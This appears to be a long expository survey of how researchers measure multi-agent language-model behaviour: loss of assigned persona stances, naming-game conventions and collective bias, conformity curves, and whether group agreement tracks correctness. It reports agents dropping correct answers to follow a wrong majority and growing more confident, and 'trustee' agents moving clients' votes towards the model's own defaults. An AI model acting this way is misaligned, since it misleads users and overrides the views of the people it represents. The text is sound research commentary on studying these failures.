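An agent's assigned opinion is easier to score than its goals. The experimenter rarely knows the goals, but wrote the opinion into the prompt and can compare it with what the agent later expresses. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues use the term "alignment drift" for the loss of an assigned stance during a discussion. In experiments on electric-vehicle subsidies, they measured this drift in two ways and controlled for changes that would have happened without any discussion.

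### From questionnaire to stance

The agents' stances come from the six-item questionnaire that they answer after each round's statements. One item, for example, is that the market should decide how quickly electric cars replace petrol ones. On the seven-point scale, 4 is neutral. If all six items count equally, the score is:

stance = (sum of the ratings' distances from 4, with the sign reversed for opposing items) / 18

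The largest possible sum is 18. Suppose an agent gives the three favourable items 6, 5 and 6 and the three opposing items 2, 3 and 3. After the reversal, its distances are 2, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 9, so its stance is 9/18, or +0.5.

The clearest test of fidelity used ten strongly committed personas, five on each side. One was "a climate scientist convinced rapid EV subsidies are a moral necessity", and another was the head of a taxpayers' union. Their starting stances were no stronger than ±0.7, so they could become either more or less extreme.

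### Displacement and sign retention

Mean displacement, D, is the average distance between an agent's starting and final stance, whatever the direction. Sign retention, S, is the proportion of agents whose final stance has the same sign as their starting stance. Here is an invented group of four:

| Persona | Start | End | Distance moved | Same side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate scientist | +0.6 | +0.9 | 0.3 | Yes |
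| Bus driver | +0.4 | +0.1 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Mechanic | −0.4 | +0.1 | 0.5 | No |
| Tax campaigner | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | Yes |

D is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0)/4, or about 0.28, and S is 3/4, or 0.75. The climate scientist and the bus driver contribute equally to D, although one became more convinced and the other nearly gave up its opinion. S does not reflect the bus driver's retreat. Under S, an agent that moved from +0.05 to −0.05 would count as having completely left its side, and so would one that ended at exactly 0.

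A signed version of D would distinguish hardening from softening. If movement away from neutral counts as positive and movement towards or past it as negative, the four agents score +0.3, −0.3, −0.5 and 0. The average is about −0.13, so the group lost conviction overall.

If the starting value is the number the experimenter assigned, D includes any gap between that number and the persona's questionnaire score. Surveying the agents before the first round and using those scores as the starting values avoids this.

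### The no-discussion control

An agent's stance can change even if nobody argues with the agent. The model may be biased towards a particular opinion, or answering the same questions twenty times may push the answers to an extreme. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues therefore also ran the same personas through the same number of surveys with no statements to read or write, though the program still showed each agent its own earlier opinions. They define the social component of drift as the drift with discussion minus the drift without it.

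This difference measures the effect of the whole discussion, not just of reading what others wrote. Agents in the control don't write anything either, and arguing for subsidies in public might itself change how an agent answers the survey. A control in which agents write statements that nobody reads would separate the effect of reading from the effect of writing.

Subtracting one D from another can also hide an effect. Suppose an agent starts at +0.5 and would drift to +0.7 alone, but ends at +0.3 after a discussion. Its displacement is 0.2 in both cases, so the social component is zero. Comparing the final stances directly would show that the discussion made a difference of 0.4.

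### Results by model

Without discussion, every agent kept its assigned side in all five models that the researchers tested this way, so S was 1.00 throughout. With discussion, the models differed widely:

| Model | D without discussion | D with discussion | Difference | S with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.03 | 1.00 |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 0.11 | 0.17 | +0.06 | 1.00 |
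| claude-sonnet-5 | 0.08 | 0.24 | +0.16 | 0.97 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 0.16 | 0.33 | +0.17 | 0.90 |
| claude-opus-5 | 0.26 | 0.51 | +0.25 | 0.60 |

Half of the claude-opus-5 agents moved by more than 0.5 in discussion, and none moved that far alone, so the drift was not limited to a few agents. Only 20% crossed the midpoint, although the fall in S to 0.60 could be read as 40% changing sides. The other 20% probably ended at exactly 0, which would mean that as many agents became neutral as changed sides.

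Nearly all the agents running on claude-sonnet-5 kept their side, although discussion tripled their displacement. A study that reported only S would not have shown this.

With gpt-4.1, D is the misleading measure. The agents that supported subsidies came to support them more strongly during the discussion, moving from an average of +0.67 to +0.91. This raised D, although they had kept their stance and S stayed at 1.00. Their peers don't seem to have caused the shift, since the agents moved slightly further without discussion. The standard deviation of final opinions was 0.85 without discussion and 0.75 with it, so discussion may even have limited how far the two camps moved apart.

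The no-discussion control matters more when the personas are less committed. The researchers also used a panel with milder descriptions and stances spaced evenly between −0.8 and +0.8. The spread among claude-opus-5 agents fell from 0.47 to 0.16 after twenty rounds of discussion, but it fell to 0.14 without any discussion, so the convergence can't be attributed to the agents persuading one another.

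### Anchoring and averaging

Two classical models of opinion change help to explain why some groups stay divided. In DeGroot's model, people repeatedly replace their opinion with an average of the opinions around them, which normally ends in consensus. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds an anchor, so that people keep giving some weight to where they started. In a simple version:

next stance = g × starting stance + (1 − g) × group average

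Suppose five agents start at +0.6 and five at −0.6, so the group average is 0. With no anchor (g = 0), they all move to 0, giving a D of 0.6 and an S of 0. With g = 0.5, they stop at +0.3 and −0.3, giving a D of 0.3 and an S of 1, so anchored agents can still disagree even if they listen to everyone indefinitely.

For the milder panel, the Friedkin–Johnsen model fit best in all five runs of gpt-4.1, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5. The same equation can describe both lasting division and near-consensus because the weights differ between models. However, a good fit doesn't show that peers caused the movement. The equation models the convergence of claude-opus-5's agents as averaging, but those agents converged just as much when they had no peers to average with.

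### Other causes and other instruments

Models can also lose an assigned role just because a conversation gets long. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that this can happen within eight rounds. One proposed cause is that the original instructions influence the model less as other text accumulates. Another is sycophancy, a trained tendency to give responses that others would welcome. The no-discussion control doesn't fully rule out an effect of length, because removing the statements also shortens what each agent reads. Length probably has a limited effect in this design, since agents respond only to the previous round.

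Asking an agent about its persona can affect what it does next, especially if the program feeds the answers back to it. *SPASM* (2026) avoids this by asking a fixed set of questions in a separate copy of the conversation before each turn, so the agent in the actual conversation never sees the questions or answers. It then compares the answers with those given at the start. The questions concern stable attributes unrelated to the topic, so they could show whether an agent still answers as a mechanic, but not whether the mechanic has started to support subsidies.

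The evidence on committed personas comes from three to five runs per model, each with ten copies of one model writing in English. With the milder panel, models ranked similarly on a second issue, the four-day working week (rank correlation 0.83), but both issues are economic policy. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues conclude that researchers should report which model they used, as they would report who took part in a survey, and ideally vary it.

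### Agents that stand in for people

Keeping to an assigned opinion matters when agents replace human participants, because the results are supposed to show what those people would do. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) restaged 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent began with the answer that one real participant had given beforehand. Only 35% of agents kept that answer in the model's ordinary chat mode, and 17% in its reasoning mode. In reasoning mode, individual accuracy rose from 11% to 85% during the discussion. This made the simulation unrealistic, since 85% of the reasoning groups improved, compared with 41% of the human groups. The same improvement would be excellent in a team built to solve puzzles.

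Agents that simulate people should sometimes change their opinions, because people do. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 2,788 people discussing contested topics in groups of four, and built an agent for each participant from their demographic details and initial opinion. On a six-point scale, discussion reduced the spread of private opinions within a group by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among agents running on an unmodified Llama model. After the researchers trained the model on human conversations, the reduction was 0.06, much closer to the human figure.

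Their measure of individual change compares each agent with its human counterpart:

update error = average of |agent's change − person's change|

If a person moves from 5 to 4 and the matching agent stays at 5, the agent's displacement is 0 but its update error is 1. Update error is a better standard than D for an agent that stands in for a person, but it requires human data. Agents can also keep to their opinions too firmly. In a small trial of Shao's method, with 20 people discussing the ethics of AI-assisted hiring, the agents held their assigned opinions more firmly than the people did.

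### Agents that represent clients

Some agents vote or negotiate on a person's behalf. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines digital representation as simulating a person's behaviour so that the decision procedure gives an outcome equivalent to the one the person would have produced. By this standard, a representative can argue in its own words, and drift from the person's stance matters if it changes the decision.

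Political theorists have long disagreed about whether a representative should act as a delegate, who follows the voters' opinions, or as a trustee, who uses independent judgement about their interests. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role in 1774. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches with invented voter profiles. As a delegate, the language model predicted how each person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good each result would be for that person over time, and the vote went to the option with the higher total.

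On contested issues, the trustee approach moved votes towards the model's default position. Agreement with Claude Sonnet's default position rose from 57% to 72% when long-term interests got most of the weight. Averaged across models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

Trustees also moved towards expert opinion on issues where experts agree, which is the case for using them. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But every model's default already matched the expert position on these issues, so the experiment can't show whether the models used good judgement on a voter's behalf or substituted their own opinions. A client who wants a trustee has to accept that it will sometimes depart from their stated views, and a fidelity score can't show whether those departures were in the client's interest.

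### When a change of stance is the right response

A mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical ought to reconsider if someone presents good evidence about their running costs. Whether changing its mind would break an agent's persona depends on the prompt. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) uses a standard instruction for agents to adjust their view only "when sufficiently persuaded", and variants that make them open-minded or stubborn. An open-minded agent that never changed its view would be unfaithful to its persona, even though D would be 0 and S would be 1.

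It is harder to tell whether an agent responded to a good argument or merely gave in. The reasons it writes are weak evidence. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) made agents answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. When an agent running on Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer in a debate, the forced answer already matched the new one 65% of the time, compared with 22% when agents reconsidered a question without seeing any peers' messages. Much of the written reasoning therefore came after the choice it was supposed to explain.

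The agents did respond to arguments, since a peer's reasoning influenced them more than its bare answer did. But identical text influenced them differently when the researchers attributed it to the agent itself instead of a peer, even though the quality of the argument was the same. An experimenter could test for persuasion by keeping the speaker and conclusion fixed and varying only how good the argument is. If a bad argument sways the agents as much as a good one, they are giving way rather than being persuaded. How strongly a majority influences them is a separate measurement.

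### Harmful roles

High fidelity to a role is also undesirable if the role is harmful. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, simulated a surgical department of seven agents discussing 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. They reused the same case reports and risk assessments in every run and changed only the prompts of the chair, who made the decision, and the deputy. An autocratic chair chose to operate immediately in 93% of runs and an avoidant one in 2%, compared with 57% for a chair with no persona. Surgery remained the eventual plan in nearly all cases, so the personas mainly affected its timing. The chairs kept to their roles very well, and their decisions depended on those roles more than a patient would want.

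The same experiment shows that an agent can adopt one part of a role and leave out another, a difference that a single fidelity score would average out. When the prompt described only the chair's personality, without rules of conduct, the autocratic chair still decided quickly and the avoidant one still delayed and ordered more tests. But the autocratic chair no longer ignored warning signs or dropped backup plans, and the avoidant one no longer passed the decision to the family. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models' safety training might explain the missing behaviour.

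Models also have trouble playing villains. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models play 800 fictional characters, and a judge model deducted points for each inconsistency with the character's traits. Average fidelity fell from 3.21 for the most virtuous characters to 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and selfish ones.

Heavily safety-trained models scored poorly at playing villains, but a low score is not necessarily a sign of good values. The models often replaced subtle manipulation with crude aggression, which was less faithful to the role and not noticeably kinder. This failure also matters for research, because a simulation of fraud will underestimate the danger if its fraudsters can't deceive anyone.

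### Role theory and the debate over personas

D and S treat a role as a script, fixed before the conversation begins. This is the functionalist view in role theory, a field of sociology and social psychology. Van Vuuren explains in *Roles* that functionalists see a role as a set of expectations that a person learns and follows. Interactionists think that people work out their roles with one another, so two employees with the same job description may end up doing different jobs. If the interactionists are right, some departure from the prompt is a normal part of working together.

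Roles can also conflict. The prompt for Mara's assistant was at fault because it told the assistant both to be easy-going and to represent her, so the assistant would have lost points on one role by keeping to the other.

AI safety researchers use "persona" in a broader sense. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that language models learn to simulate many characters from their initial training text, and that later training refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users meet. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures drift away from this default character inside the model, and finds the most drift in conversations about therapy and philosophy and little in those about coding. "Persona drift" can therefore mean moving away from either an assigned persona or the default Assistant. An agent that stops playing the climate scientist and answers as the Assistant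 has drifted in the first sense by returning to its default.

Some researchers hope to find a persona that reliably behaves well and use it to build or oversee other systems. The essay *Concerns About Personas, Multi-Agent Alignment, and Role Theory* objects that a persona's stability depends on whom it interacts with. A school bully may be a considerate leader in a Scout troop, so watching him at camp is little help in predicting how he behaves in class. Likewise, tests of a model apply only to the persona it showed during them, and other agents' expectations may gradually change that persona.

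The argument is speculative and assumes that groups of language models resemble groups of people. The subsidy experiments give it some support, since every claude-opus-5 agent kept its side when alone and would have passed a test that involved no discussion. But gpt-4.1 and gemini-3.7-flash agents also kept theirs when they were with other agents. An opinion about car subsidies may also be much easier to change than a refusal to cause harm, which developers train into the model.

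The essay accepts that developers could limit drift by steering agents back to their persona or resetting them between tasks. It calls the drawback an alignment tax, because agents held to a fixed role can't develop the specialised and complementary roles that make a team useful. Specifying which parts of a role may change could reduce this drawback. For example, a planning agent might be allowed to take over a colleague's work but not to stop reporting overspending. The experimenter would then score only the failure to report overspending as drift.

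## Measuring agreement and the pull of the majority

Agreement is easy to score when agents choose between two options. If Nₐ agents in a group of N support option a and N_b support option b, the collective opinion is:

m = (Nₐ − N_b) / N

The measure is 1 if everyone supports a, −1 if everyone supports b, and 0 if the group is evenly split. A group of 50 that divides 45 to 5 scores 0.8 if the majority supports a and −0.8 if it supports b. The absolute value of the score is the level of agreement.

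The score doesn't show why the agents agree. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) names three possibilities: the agents reasoned their way to an answer together, the model has a systematic bias towards it, or chance put one option ahead and the other agents followed. A single run can't distinguish these, so researchers repeat the simulation many times and compare the outcomes with what the agents choose before they influence one another.

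### The naming game

The naming game is a standard experiment on how conventions form. A program draws two agents at random, and each picks a word without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent then learns what the other picked, and the program adds the encounter to both memories before drawing another pair. The prompt describes a game with one partner and never mentions a group, so nothing in it rewards a group-wide convention.

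In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), groups of 24 agents chose among ten letters. With three of the four models, the whole group settled on one letter within 15 rounds of 24 encounters each. Some letters won much more often than others, even when the model had picked evenly among them on its first move. The researchers call this collective bias.

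When Llama 3.1 70B agents had just two letters to choose from, Q and M, they picked M 51% of the time on the first move, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even choice. On the second move, they nearly always repeated a letter that had matched or switched to their partner's letter after a mismatch, and they picked M 49% of the time. A preference for M appeared on the third move, most clearly among agents that had failed to match twice. Those that had just seen a partner pick M switched to M 85% of the time, but those that had just seen Q switched to Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the memories agents were likely to have at that point, they picked M 56% of the time. From then on, agents saw M and matched on it more often, which made them pick it even more.

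Testing a single agent's first choice would miss this bias, because the bias lies in how the model responds to past encounters, and a new agent has had none.

### Amplification, induction and reversal

The follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as "he" and "she". Flint, Aiello and colleagues used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B). All agents in a group ran on the same model, and each remembered its last five encounters.

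Individual bias is the probability that an agent with an empty memory picks a given word. Collective bias is the proportion of runs in which the group settles on that word. The researchers count a gap between the two as collective misalignment, and they found three forms of it in groups of 24 agents.

Amplification makes an existing lean stronger. GPT-4o and Llama agents both leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups settled on "Mexican" more often than the individual lean would suggest. Induction creates a new lean. Both models were neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African". In reversal, the group settles on the word its members were initially less likely to choose. Both models leaned towards "straight" over "gay" on the first move, but most of their groups ended up with "gay".

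The classical naming game uses simple simulated agents with a fixed bias and produces only amplification. Language models can produce the other two forms because their preferences change with the contents of their memory. The direction also depends on the model. All four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but Phi-4 and QwQ-32B groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

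### What changes with group size

For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the probability that a group settled on "African" rose steadily with its size:

| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Simple arithmetic helps explain why group size matters. Suppose each agent independently has a 56% chance of picking a particular word. That word will have a majority in 59% of groups of three, 89% of groups of 101 and practically all groups of 1,001. This is only an analogy, because the agents in the naming game influence one another, but luck matters less in large groups there too. A few early matches can decide the outcome among three agents, but in a group of 1,000 these chance effects largely cancel out and the word the model slightly prefers wins.

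Group size can change the direction of the bias. With Llama, small groups followed the initial lean towards "straight", and the reversal to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more. A pilot study with four agents would have missed the reversal.

Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents (Llama, "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (QwQ-32B, "Black" and "White"). Large Llama groups often failed to agree when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

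*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) concludes that the same behaviour might count as a social norm in a group of ten but not in a group of 10,000. If a convention is arbitrary, it should be able to turn out differently in another run. A small group's convention can, but in groups above the threshold size the outcome is fixed in advance.

The researchers simulated the agents by drawing their words from stored probabilities instead of running 10,000 live language models. With two words to choose from, an agent that remembers up to five encounters can have 1,365 different memories, and the researchers recorded the model's word probabilities for each. In the study's preprint, they checked this method with a shorter memory by comparing the stored probabilities with 1,000 live answers for each of 64 memories. The difference was significant at the 5% level for four memories, about as many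 as chance alone would produce.

The results are robust within this design, but the design is far from a conversation. When agents also gave short reasons for their choices, bias still arose from neutral agents and grew with group size, but the researchers did not establish whether reversal occurs there too. The design also lets agents mix freely, whereas most agents in a real system deal with a few regular partners. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) runs the same game with the same four models on networks.

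### Do the models just know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such experiments. They gave 14 models the original study's prompt and asked what it resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success was to repeat it. Many also predicted that the players would converge. A group that converges might therefore be reproducing published findings instead of developing its own convention.

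The original researchers responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They asked several models whether the prompt described one opponent or a population, and every answer was one opponent. Agents that repeated their first successful word would also hinder a group-wide convention, because different pairs first match on different words.

The objection weakens any claim that convergence shows models inventing conventions as people do, but it is less of a problem for collective bias. Knowing that players usually converge gives an agent no reason to favour M over Q, and the literature on coordination games can't explain why GPT-4o groups choose "his" and Phi-4 groups choose "her".

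### Conformity and bias as two numbers

Agents in the naming game see only their own recent encounters. In the experiments in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, each agent instead sees a list of all the other agents' current opinions, but not its own previous one, before choosing. Researchers can therefore measure the pull of the majority directly by varying how many of the listed agents support each side.

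De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues fitted the answers with one curve:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

P(m) is the probability that an agent picks opinion a when the collective opinion is m. The tanh function is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1, so P runs from 0 to 1. Conformity, β, determines how steep the curve is. At β = 0 the agent is equally likely to pick either opinion, regardless of what the others think, and at very high values it nearly always picks the majority opinion. Bias, h, shifts the curve sideways. An agent with h = 0.2 is equally likely to pick either opinion when m = −0.2, so it takes a 60 to 40 majority for b to cancel out the agent's bias towards a.

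With β = 2 and h = 0.2, the agent picks a with probability 69% when the group is evenly split. If the others are 45 to 5 in favour of b (m = −0.8), the probability falls to 8%.

The curve comes from physics, where it describes how atoms in a magnet line up with their neighbours and with an external field. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, had already used it without the bias term to describe arbitrary choices. It fitted nine of the ten models they plotted. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sometimes went against a small majority.

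Without a bias, the curve also indicates how large a group can be and still agree completely. When everyone supports a, an agent switches to b with a probability of about e^(−2β). The expected number of dissenters in a group of N agents is therefore below one if N × e^(−2β) < 1, or β > ½ ln N. This threshold is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000.

In the 2024 experiments, β also fell for most models as the group grew, which limited the size of group that could coordinate. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still coordinated at 1,000, the largest size tested. In the newer study, however, β stayed level or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents for the three models checked.

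These limits may be consistent with the naming game, in which larger groups became more predictable. An agent in the naming game reads about five encounters regardless of group size, while an agent in these experiments has to read a list that grows with every added member.

Such agreement is also a modest achievement. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says the 2024 study, published in *Science Advances* in August 2026, shows that "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

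### When a group stays stuck against its own lean

Conformity can keep a group of agents on a side they would not have chosen if they had started evenly split. This can happen only for some values of β and h, and a short derivation gives the boundary.

In a large group, the average opinion of agents that have just chosen is 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh[β(m + h)]. The group stops moving when this matches the opinion it already has:

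m = tanh[β(m + h)]

Suppose h is positive, so the agents lean towards a. The group can still get stuck on b if the equation has a stable solution with negative m. On a graph, the solutions are the points where the S-shaped curve crosses the diagonal. Increasing h shifts the curve left until its negative part only just touches the diagonal. If h increases further, the negative solutions disappear.

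Where the two lines touch, they have the same slope. The diagonal has a slope of 1, and the curve has a slope of β(1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]). Since tanh[β(m + h)] equals m at a solution, the condition is:

β(1 − m²) = 1, so m = −√(1 − 1/β)

The last step is to find the h that belongs to this m. Applying artanh, the inverse of tanh, to both sides of the equilibrium equation gives artanh(m) = β(m + h), or h = artanh(m)/β − m. Inserting the value of m gives the boundary:

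h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β)) / β

For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so h_c = 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. A group can therefore get stuck with a bias of 0.2 but not with a bias of 0.3.

With β = 2 and h = 0.2, the equilibrium equation has three solutions: 0.98, −0.43 and −0.87. The middle one is unstable, and groups that start above it tend to move towards 0.98, while those that start below it tend to move towards −0.87. A group of 50 that starts with 20 supporters of a will usually reach near-unanimous support for a. If it starts with only 10, it will usually settle at about 3, even though each agent would favour a in an evenly split group.

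With stronger conformity, a group can get stuck despite a stronger bias. The boundary for the bias rises from 0 at β = 1 to 0.54 at β = 4, and no group gets stuck below β = 1. The calculation assumes a very large group. In a small one, a run of unlikely choices can eventually carry the group back across the watershed, so physicists call the stuck state metastable (long-lived but not permanent).

### How common are stuck groups?

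The researchers fitted β and h for nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions, mostly on political and social issues. Groups usually had 50 agents. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs were in the metastable region, where |h| is below the boundary. The share was about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini.

One pair was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Gemma 3 27B groups always settled on self-identification from an even start, but when 90% of the agents started on the other side, almost all the groups stayed there. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma groups always returned to renewable energy, whatever the starting position. Llama 3.1 8B groups, unlike Gemma groups, always returned to their preferred side on the gender pair.

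To test the boundary, the researchers took 20 random pairs for each model and started ten groups with 95% of the agents on the side that the model did not favour. Groups below the boundary mostly stayed on that side, and those above it mostly returned to the favoured side. This is good evidence for the theory because β and h come from single answers, while the test used whole runs.

A temporary influence can also have a lasting effect. The researchers added committed agents, which never changed their opinion, and later removed them. In the metastable region, the remaining agents could stay in the new position indefinitely. On renewable energy, however, they returned to their original position even when the committed group had been several times their size. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so those rounds could affect them only through the list of current opinions that each agent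 read.

Committed agents can also overturn conventions in the naming game. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that the share required ranged from a few per cent to well over half, depending on the model and on which word the group had adopted. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), two models kept their convention at every share of committed agents tested. Experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%, so a simulation whose agents converge plausibly may still misrepresent how large a minority is needed to overturn a convention in a human group.

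### A model's lean is not a standard of right

Both lines of research compare a group's position with the preference of the model it runs on, so "misaligned" can only mean that the two differ. People disagree deeply about gender self-identification, and Gemma's preference does not settle the question. A group of Gemma agents that ends on the other side counts as collectively misaligned, but the same position could count as aligned if the group ran on a model with the opposite preference. The hundred pairs also include pizza and pasta, and a group stuck on the dish its model prefers less would be misaligned in the same sense.

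A group's departure from its members' lean can even be an improvement. For example, a model's agents might pick "he" over "she" 80% of the time when alone, while groups of them settle on each word equally often. By the naming-game definition, these groups have departed from their members' preferences, but most people who worry about gender bias would prefer the groups' choices.

Flint and colleagues explicitly describe their measure as internal to the coordination process and distinct from misalignment with human values, and they don't claim that any of the outcomes is desirable. The conformity paper, however, calls its agents "individually aligned" and warns that a tipped group would deviate systematically from human values. The measurements don't support these claims, because the researchers never compared the models' leanings with anyone's values.

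The researchers estimated h from answers that agents gave while looking at a list of other opinions, and it tended to shrink as the list got longer, so it isn't quite what an agent prefers when it is alone. Across five versions of the prompt, the curve kept its shape, but β and h changed enough that some pairs might be in the metastable region with one wording and outside it with another. A figure such as "60% of pairs" therefore describes a particular combination of model, prompt and group size.

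### Agreement and correctness

Questions with known answers let researchers compare agreement with accuracy, and a group can agree more without being right more often. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen Van, Kieu Thi Thu and colleagues (2026) gave three agents multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each agent analysed the question alone and voted, then read a short report combining the three analyses and voted again.

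| | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | 81% → 97% | 90% → 96% | 56% → 84% |
| Accuracy of unanimous votes | 90% → 85% | 94% → 92% | 80% → 71% |
| Unanimous and wrong, of all questions | 8% → 15% | 5% → 8% | 11% → 24% |
| Accuracy of the group's answer | 84% → 83% | 91% → 91% | 67% → 67% |

The arrows show the change from before to after consultation. Unanimity rose for every model, but the group's answers were barely more accurate, so many of the new unanimous votes were wrong.

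The reason is that dissenters gave way whether or not they were right. When the first vote split two to one, a lone agent with the correct answer adopted the majority's wrong one in 59–72% of cases, across the three models and two sets of questions. Lone agents with a wrong answer joined the majority only slightly more often, in 63–78% of cases. In a simulation where only the wrong dissenters switched, unanimity rose just as much but remained nearly as good a sign of correctness as before, so convergence did no harm in itself.

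With Qwen3-32B, consultation made agreement much less useful for deciding which answers a doctor should check. Overall, 16.7% of final answers were wrong. If the system referred the fifth of the questions with the least agreement to a doctor, the error rate among the rest was 10.2% when it used the first votes and 15.5% when it used the votes after consultation.

Agents may also become more confident as they move towards a mistake. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes seven agents that considered whether spiders approach people. At first, four correctly answered that spiders keep away, with confidence of about 0.6. After three rounds, the group agreed on the wrong answer. The agent that had been most confident in the right answer, at 0.63, now gave the wrong one with a confidence of 0.80. One of the justifications given was the group's agreement.

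Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found that unanimous peers swayed models more when the peers were wrong than when they were right. Four small open models answered a question, saw the answers of six invented peers and answered again. The models abandoned a correct answer 16% of the time when the peers were divided and 63% of the time when the peers were unanimously wrong. Unanimously correct peers raised the rate at which models corrected a wrong answer from 33% to 52%.

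The comparison isn't entirely fair to the peers, because a model's wrong answers tend to be on harder questions and the peers gave no reasons that could have helped. The averages also hide large differences between models. Peers who were unanimously wrong misled Qwen2.5-7B in 96% of cases and Gemma 2 9B in only 18%, but the Gemma model also hardly ever accepted a correction.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models conform more to the majority. In both studies of the response curve, more capable models generally followed the majority more closely. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that larger and more accurate models conformed less to a unanimous wrong majority, and that harder tasks produced more conformity. The type of question probably explains the difference. Other agents' answers may be the best information available when the choice is arbitrary or a matter of opinion,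 but a model that can work out the answer can weigh its own reasoning against the majority's. If so, a β measured on opinions is a poor guide to how the same model behaves on a medical question.

Discussion can also correct a group whose majority is wrong, because a minority with the right answer may convince the rest. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) models this with two quantities: how accurate the agents are alone and how often they withhold dissent. Discussion can do better than a simple majority vote if agents withhold dissent rarely enough.

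### What the measures are still good for

Collective bias is a useful measure when the experimenter has an independent reason to want a particular outcome. For example, someone who wants a team of agents to use "he" and "she" equally often can compare the group's results with 50%, and will find imbalances that a test of individual agents would miss. The comparison has to use the intended group size, because Llama's bias changed direction at six agents.

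An experimenter can estimate the response curve's β and h by showing a series of invented opinion lists to one agent at a time. This takes much less computation than running whole groups, and it indicates which topics are likely to produce stuck groups. Those topics then need runs from several starting positions. If groups that start 45 to 5 in favour of an option keep it, and groups that start 5 to 45 reject it, their final agreement mainly reflects the starting split the experimenter chose.

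For questions with a right answer, the experimenter should record each agent's answer before it sees the others', because a unanimous final vote doesn't show whether the agents agreed from the start. In the medical experiment, unanimous final answers were correct 81–94% of the time when the agents had also agreed before consultation, but only 58–63% of the time when they had started out split two to one.

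## Measuring shared language and shared beliefs in dialogue

Two agents can vote for the same option and mean different things by it. Suppose Mara's and Joel's assistants both write that the meeting is at "the station café", but the station has two cafés and each assistant means a different one. The assistants agree on the decision and the wording, but Mara and Joel will not meet. As psychologists of language use the term, the assistants are aligned at the level of words but not at the level of meaning.

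Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, use the term "situation model" for a person's picture of what is under discussion: who is involved, where, when and why. They think that alignment mostly comes from priming, in which hearing an expression makes a person more likely to use it. People who use the same words then tend to form the same picture, but two people may both talk about John without noticing that they mean different people.

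*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) puts more weight on deliberate joint effort. One person presents a description, and the other accepts, questions or corrects it before they move on. In each of six rounds of the experiment, eight pairs of students had to put twelve abstract figures in the same order without seeing each other's cards. One student first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the last round called it "the ice skater". The average description fell from 41 words per figure in the first round to 8 in the last.

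Psychologists call such a shorthand a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between particular partners. But Metzing and Brennan note in *When conceptual pacts are broken* that people may also repeat an expression simply because they have already linked it to the object. A change of partner can distinguish between the two explanations, because someone relying on a pact should explain "the ice skater" to a newcomer. Researchers therefore have to specify whether they are measuring overlap in wording, a pact between particular partners, or a match in beliefs.

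### Counting shared words

A common measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either:

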